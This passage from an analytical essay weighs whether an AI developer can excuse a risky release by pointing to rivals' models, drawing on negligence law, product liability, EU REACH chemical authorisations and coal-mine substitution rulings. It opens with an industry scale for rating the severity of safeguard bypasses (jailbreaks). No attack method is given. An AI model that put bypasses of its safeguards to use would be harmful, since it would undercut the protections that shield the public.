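Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. One of the four proposed criteria is "capability gain", meaning how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools. A bypass scores low on this criterion if weaker, widely available models can already do what it enables. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

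Capability gain in effect measures 1 − r for a single behaviour, which researchers can test by giving the same task to several models. That makes it more reliable than a general claim that rivals are just as dangerous. But the score for a given bypass will fall whenever any company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, so this criterion could gradually weaken too. The companies drafting the scale also sell many of the models that would count as existing tools.

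A developer can consistently argue that its model is valuable and that a particular bypass adds no danger, because the two claims concern different tasks. Fable 5 might be the best model for a long programming project but no better than Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, at the task the Amazon researchers gave it. The developer is inconsistent if it cites rivals' models to dismiss a whole category of risk but ignores them when calculating the benefit.

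### Whether a pause by one company achieves little

In 2026, people on several sides of the AI debate argued that one company's pause would not help much. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that such a pause "would accomplish little". OpenAI argued in November that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

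A developer that says a lone pause would achieve little, yet would deprive the public of large benefits, is claiming that r is close to 100 per cent and s is low. These claims are hard to reconcile, because rivals that continue will supply benefits as well as dangers. Putting r at 90 per cent and s at 10 per cent multiplies the claimed ratio by nine. To justify that, the developer would have to show that the danger moves to rivals' models far more easily than the benefit does.

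When one developer holds back a model, the risk of misuse might move to rival models more fully than the benefit does, since an attacker can switch models in an afternoon while a hospital may need months. This is less plausible for accidents, because users who move to a rival take both the benefit and the risk of accidents with them. For loss of control, r (the share of the risk that remains when one developer holds back) is low unless the models share a flaw or other companies are already very likely to cause a catastrophe.

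The claims are easier to reconcile if the loss falls on the company. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses can easily lose customers while the public loses little. On HSE's narrow reading, which counts only the developer's own losses, the sacrifice in the example is 8 units, and the developer could refuse the delay only if r were above 60 per cent.

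Anthropic goes further and argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the formula, r would be above 100 per cent. This is possible, as the example of a more accident-prone rival showed, but only if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that replace it. Felstead observes that every leading lab might believe this about itself and so keep going, although they cannot all be right.

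The weakness of a lone delay can also be a reason for a joint one. Suppose an attacker could do 5 units of harm with either the developer's model or the rival's, and is willing to wait a month for the rival's release. If only one company delays, the attacker uses the other's model. The delay removes no risk, so the company may refuse. If both delay and use the time to block the attack, they remove all 5 units. The joint limit is then 50, above the joint loss of 38 calculated earlier, so both companies must accept the delay.

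Competition law could block an agreement between developers to hold back models. Felstead explains that US courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without examining the reasons for them. A statute requiring every developer to stop at a set level of danger would largely remove this obstacle.

Experience suggests that a developer can at least survive pausing alone. When an open letter in 2023 asked every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months, none did. But OpenAI paused in September, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by six weeks, and not because of an accident. On 18 November, these two companies still had the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index. This evidence is limited, because a delay in training mostly affects later models.

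### When a careful leader changes other companies' behaviour

The calculation has so far treated rivals' safety practices as fixed. If they copy a careful developer, its safeguard removes some of the risk from their models as well as its own. Let L be the value of that extra reduction. With B again standing for the claimed risk reduction, the total is

B × (1 − r) + L

In the example, with r at 50 per cent, the delay directly removes 1 unit of risk. The developer must accept the delay if L is at least 0.28, because that raises the limit to 12.8. If the rival's model also carries 2 units of risk, the developer's example would need to cut that risk by 14 per cent to reach this value of L. Even if all the harm from the developer's own model would happen anyway, the developer would have to accept the delay if its example cut the rival's risk by 64 per cent.

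There is some evidence that companies copy each other. Anthropic published the first framework of its kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. They add that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. A company that copies a framework also may not make its models any safer.

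Anthropic's new policy makes part of this influence a rule. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily promise to delay a model until it has. If every developer made the same promise, a company considering a new safeguard could count on a larger L.

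A leader can also influence others for the worse. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have prompted the collective action the company says is missing. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on is unlikely to have the same effect.

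The forgone benefit also depends on which safeguard rivals copy. If they copy a six-month delay, users lose their best substitutes and the forgone benefit rises towards 24 units. If they copy a filter or a better test for dangerous abilities, they can often still release models on time, so risk falls across the industry while s stays high. A developer that hopes to lead by example therefore has good reason to publish how its filters and tests work and to make them easy for competitors to adopt.

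## How courts and regulators treat the claim that others would supply it

Developers may point to their rivals to excuse a risky release, and critics may point to the same rivals to argue that the public would lose little from a delay. Both are predicting what others would do. Courts and regulators have judged such predictions for decades, in disputes over slow vehicles, gas pipes, food cans and coal mines. None of the disputes below involved an AI model, so we can only infer how their rules would apply to an AI developer.

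### Negligence and the safer road

American courts decide whether someone was negligent by weighing the risk of an act against its usefulness. In *Mills v. Charles Roberts Air Conditioning Appliances*, the Arizona Supreme Court listed as factors the likelihood of injuring others, the seriousness of the injury, and "the interest which he must sacrifice to avoid the risk". Asquith weighed much the same things in *Edwards*, but he let the mine owner refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

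The Arizona court added that the relevant usefulness may be that of "the particular manner" in which someone acts. It discussed an earlier case about a coffee grinder in a shop. A shopkeeper may have a good reason to own a grinder without having one to keep it where a child can reach it. By analogy, a developer would have to defend the value of releasing its model now, without more testing, rather than the value of the model itself.

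The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of American case law that many courts follow, deals with alternatives in section 292. One of the factors it lists for judging how useful an act was is the chance that "another and less dangerous course of conduct" would serve the same interest adequately. If the safer course would serve it just as well, the official comment calls the risk clearly unreasonable. If the safer course would serve it less well, the act is unreasonable only if

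extra risk > extra benefit

Both sides of this comparison use the safer course as their baseline. In the worked example of a six-month delay, releasing the model immediately adds 2 units of risk and 12.8 units of benefit. That release would not be negligent, although the gross disproportion test, with its limit of 20, requires the delay. Substitutes would have to replace about 97 per cent of the claimed 60 units of benefit before an immediate release became negligent.

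The comment also assumes that the person who acted could have taken the safer course. For a developer, that would mean testing for longer, adding a filter or limiting access to vetted customers. A rival's release is somebody else's conduct, so it doesn't fit this factor well, though a court could still consider it when deciding how much the public gained from the developer's haste.

A court may want strong proof that an alternative would have worked, as an Oregon case shows. A company was moving a log loader along a public highway at night, at 8 to 12 miles an hour, when an accident happened. The injured person wanted to tell the jury about a private road beside the highway, and offered evidence that police had sent 30 or 40 vehicles down it without difficulty after the crash. The trial judge excluded the evidence and the Oregon Supreme Court agreed, partly because it showed only that cars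 could use the road, not that a vehicle as heavy as the loader could.

Justice Tongue dissented in *Cutsforth v. Kinzua Corporation*. He pointed out that the loader had large rubber tyres and that the company had never said it couldn't use the road. The jury had put 44 per cent of the fault on the company, and he thought the missing evidence might have raised that above half.

Under the majority's approach, showing that a substitute works for most people would not be enough. Programmers mostly went back to an older Claude model when they lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but that is equivalent to the 30 or 40 cars. We can infer little from it about a hospital whose lawyers have approved only one supplier.

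Rivals could matter more when a court considers causation. An injured person generally has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If an attacker used the developer's model, the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's. The developer would then be claiming that r, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, is 100 per cent for that attack.

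### Product liability and the safer product

People injured by a product can often sue its maker by showing that the product was defective, without proving carelessness. In a 1973 article, the American law professor John Wade listed seven factors for judging whether a product is too dangerous to sell, and many courts have used them since. The third is whether a substitute exists that "would meet the same need and not be as unsafe". The fourth is whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive. The others are the product's usefulness, its dangers, users' awareness of those dangers, their ability to avoid them, and whether the manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries through its prices or insurance.

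A rival's model that is equally useful and equally dangerous is not the kind of substitute Wade meant. The earlier formula leads to the same conclusion, because a substitute strengthens the case for a safeguard only if it replaces a larger share of the benefit (s) than of the harm (r).

Wade's factor is cruder than the formula because it only separates substitutes that are as unsafe as the original product from those that aren't. But it still helps identify the right substitutes. The developer's own older model will often qualify, because it is usually less capable of doing harm. A rival's model with strict safeguards, such as the public version of GPT-5.5, may also qualify. An open-weight model whose protections anyone can remove probably won't.

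The injured person usually has to prove the case. In *Tincher v Omega Flex* (2014), about gas tubing that caused a house fire after a lightning strike, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must prove the product was in a "defective condition". The plaintiff can do this by showing either that the danger is unknowable and unacceptable to an ordinary consumer, or that a reasonable person would think the likelihood and seriousness of harm outweighed the cost of precautions.

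California's rule is less favourable to manufacturers. Since *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person there can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California. If California courts treated a model as a product, a developer might have to prove the benefits of its design. If it measured those benefits against having no AI, the injured person could easily challenge the figure by pointing to a safer model that did the same job.

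Neither section 292 nor Wade's list assigns weights to its factors, so two juries could hear the same evidence and disagree. European chemicals law is more specific.

### Chemicals and the years of lost profit

Under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, a company needs an authorisation to use certain very hazardous substances. The European Commission decides after taking advice from two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). *Granting of authorisations* (2021), the version of the rule that Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires the government to authorise a use if the company adequately controls the risk. For substances with no known safe dose, the company must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. ECHA (2013) told applicants that a suitable alternative must be technically and economically feasible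 and less risky. A substitute that is just as dangerous therefore doesn't count, as under Wade's third factor.

In 2023, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gave its opinion on a request by the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to keep using chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, until the end of 2028. The company uses it to coat steel for food cans at one plant in France and one in Spain, and wanted to continue while can-makers tested a replacement, low-tin steel. ECHA's socio-economic committee accepted that if the request were refused, low-tin steel would meet less than half of current demand from 2025. Can-makers would import the rest or move abroad.

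The committee then added up what Europe would lose.

| Effect of refusing | Committee's estimate |
|---|---|
| ArcelorMittal's lost profit | €16m to €30m |
| Suppliers' lost profit | €4m to €8m |
| Extra costs for can-makers | €4m to €20m |
| Unemployment | €20m to €60m |
| Carbon dioxide from shipping | €0.5m to €2m |
| Saving on converting production lines | −€4m to −€20m |
| Total | €40.5m to €100m |

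Can-makers would buy steel from Japan and Korea instead, so their entry covers only shipping, at €51 a tonne, and a 3 per cent higher price. It excludes the value of cans because people would still have them. This is a forgone benefit rather than a claimed one. The committee also counts losses to customers, suppliers and workers, which HSE's narrow reading of the sacrifice excludes.

ArcelorMittal claimed seven years of lost profit, and the committee cut this to two. It followed its own note on evaluating changes in producer surplus, roughly the profit companies make from supplying a product. ECHA (2021) had put the approach on the committee's agenda for agreement. The default is two years of lost profit if a suitable alternative is generally available in the EU and four years if not.

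The reasoning is that when one company stops, its competitors take over its customers, and it can sell its equipment or put it to other uses. Society's loss therefore shrinks over time, even though the company may go on missing the income for a decade. Mankiw and Whinston's business-stealing effect is the same idea applied to new companies entering a market. If profits were the same each year, cutting the claim from seven years to two would remove about 70 per cent of it.

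The committee recommended the authorisation, and the cut didn't affect that outcome. It put the cancer risk from continued use at about €394,000, so the benefits were 103 to 254 times as large. Even with all the lost profit left out, the low estimate of the benefits would have been about €20m.

An alternative can be "generally available" before the applicant can use it. In a draft opinion on a consortium of aerospace and defence companies, ECHA treated substitutes already used elsewhere in the market as generally available, even though none had the certification these companies needed for their aircraft parts. The consortium therefore had to submit a plan for switching, but it did not have to stop. A similar rule for AI might treat a rival's model as generally available once programmers were using it, while allowing extra time for customers with long approval procedures.

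The aerospace companies also argued that competitors in Europe would gain little from a refusal because it would cover the whole industry. This is a reason to doubt that markets always adjust. The committee only noted the argument, but it is a good one, and it applies equally to AI safeguards that cover every developer.

The committee was more sceptical of what the companies said they would do if ECHA turned them down. The companies had described moving production out of Europe as the most likely outcome, but neither of the two large manufacturers in their survey had chosen it, and the committee called the scenario "somewhat artificial". It also used the lower of two estimates of lost profit, €3.3bn, and counted two years of it instead of its usual four. A regulator could similarly test an AI developer's forecast by asking the developer's largest customers what they would do during a delay.

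Copying the two-year figure would achieve nothing in AI, because a six-month delay falls entirely within it. A regulator could still apply the principle over a shorter period, for example by counting only the profit a developer lost in the first three months. In the worked example, the developer's counted loss would fall from 8 units to 3.2. Applying the same cut-off to users' losses would be unfair, because users who cannot switch still lose 4 units each in month 6, when most others have a rival's model that is just as good.

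Under REACH, the committee also left harm from foreign producers out of its risk estimate. ArcelorMittal warned that these producers might take over the European market while still using chromium, but the estimate covered only workers and neighbours at the two European plants. The committee therefore lowered the benefit to account for foreign supply, but didn't lower the risk reduction to account for the harm that supply would cause. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people who live near those plants, since closing a line removes its fumes regardless of what producers do in Korea. It would be a mistake with AI misuse, because an attacker in any country can use a foreign model against the same victims.

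### Who has to prove that no alternative exists

Sweden challenged the European Commission for authorising the use of lead chromate pigments in paint, and the EU's General Court ruled in Sweden's favour in 2019. The court held that the applicant must prove that no suitable alternative is available. If real uncertainty remains after everyone has submitted their evidence, the Commission must refuse authorisation.

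ClientEarth (2021), an environmental law charity, wanted ECHA's committees to give a negative opinion whenever evidence was weak or missing, instead of recommending a shorter authorisation or stricter conditions. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, gives a reason for strictness in *Lost at SEA*. It says ECHA's review of its first 100 opinions found that applicants had overestimated the benefits to society in 75 per cent of cases, mostly by exaggerating lost jobs and profits. ChemSec adds that applications often leave out what competitors and suppliers of alternatives would gain from a refusal.

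AI developers have similar reasons to exaggerate, which further supports placing the burden of proof on them. But a strict version of the European rule would be harsh on a developer with a new kind of model. The developer can't test rivals' unreleased models, so it can't prove what its customers will be able to buy in four months.

### Coal that somebody else would dig

In the coal cases, the company argues that its mine does no extra harm because somebody else will certainly supply the coal if it doesn't. REACH applicants argue the opposite, that nobody else can supply what they make.

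*WildEarth Guardians v Bureau of Land Management* (2017) concerned a US federal agency's approval of leases covering about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The agency reasoned that refusing the leases would make no real difference to carbon dioxide emissions, because power stations would burn coal from elsewhere. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agency had no evidence for this assumption of perfect substitution. It also called the assumption irrational, because taking that much coal off the market should raise its price and lead people to burn less of it. The court sent the decision back to the agency but left the leases in place.

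A standard economic formula shows what the agency would have had to believe. Let S be the percentage by which other suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and D the percentage by which buyers cut back. For a small reduction in supply, the share that other suppliers replace is

S ÷ (S + D)

If S is 2 and D is 0.5, other suppliers replace 80 per cent. The share reaches 100 per cent only if buyers ignore the price completely or those suppliers can expand without limit at the same cost.

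*Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) concerned a proposed open-cut mine in New South Wales that would have supplied coal for making steel. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy their coal from other mines. Chief Judge Preston found this speculative and unproven. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might have the same impact. He refused the mine on other grounds too, including its effects on the landscape and the local community.

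Several later courts reasoned similarly. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, another US appeals court, rejected a federal agency's estimate that drilling for oil off Alaska would lead to slightly lower emissions than not drilling. The agency had assumed that dirtier oil would replace the Alaskan oil if it was not drilled, and had left out the fall in foreign consumption as prices rose. Its estimate implied that r is above 100 per cent, as does Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In 2022 the Land Court of Queensland recommended against a large coal mine after rejecting a similar argument about substitution. In 2024 the High Court in London quashed permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven after finding a legal flaw in the assumption that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions.

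Other courts have been more lenient. Also in 2024, Australia's Full Federal Court upheld decisions by the environment minister, who had reasoned partly that if two mines didn't go ahead, other coal would replace their output. The court was reviewing whether the minister had acted lawfully, whereas Preston had been deciding for himself whether the mine should proceed. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews, so an American agency with some evidence of substitution would probably now find that claim easier to defend.

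Only one of Preston's two reasons, the lack of evidence, applies to lost benefits. His other reason is about excuses for causing harm. If a patient gets a good diagnosis from a rival's model, that benefit is not lost, and subtracting it from what the developer gave up by holding back its model does not excuse anyone for causing harm.

A critic who assumes that rivals would replace all of a model's benefit therefore makes the same mistake as the agency in Wyoming. But a critic rarely needs so strong a claim. In the worked example, if none of the harm would happen anyway, the developer must accept the delay once substitutes supply two-thirds of the 60 claimed units. A critic could establish that much with customers' records and tests on their real work. The same standard should apply to a developer that wants to relax a safeguard because of a rival's model, as some companies' frameworks allow.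 The developer would need evidence about what attackers would do.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Which substitutes count | Who must prove the point | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, section 292 | A less dangerous course open to the defendant | The injured person | When the defendant acted |
| Product liability, Wade's factors | A safer product that meets the same need | Usually the injured person; in California the manufacturer may have to justify its design | Usually when the product went on sale |
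| REACH | A feasible alternative with lower risk | The applicant, who must show there is none | Two or four years of lost profit |
| Coal cases | Other supplies, if there is evidence for them | The agency or company relying on them | No fixed period |
| Gross disproportion test | No settled rule | The duty-holder | Before the duty-holder decides |

Equally harmful substitutes are relevant only in the coal cases, because the company there uses them to argue about the harm. Under the other three sets of rules with a settled answer, only a safer substitute counts. A regulator applying the gross disproportion test to AI could follow those three by counting a rival's model in full only if it were at least somewhat safer. Alternatively, the regulator could count every substitute and adjust the risk as well. The second method is more accurate but needs an estimate of r, which is harder to measure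 than s.

REACH authorisations also expire. ECHA's usual review periods are four, seven and twelve years, after which the company has to show again that it has no alternative. ArcelorMittal's plan for switching to low-tin steel had eleven milestones, from laboratory work to approval by the last can-makers. A developer that says its customers cannot manage without a new model could write a similar plan for a delay of months, listing which customers cannot use a safer model yet, what is stopping them, and when they expect to be able to.
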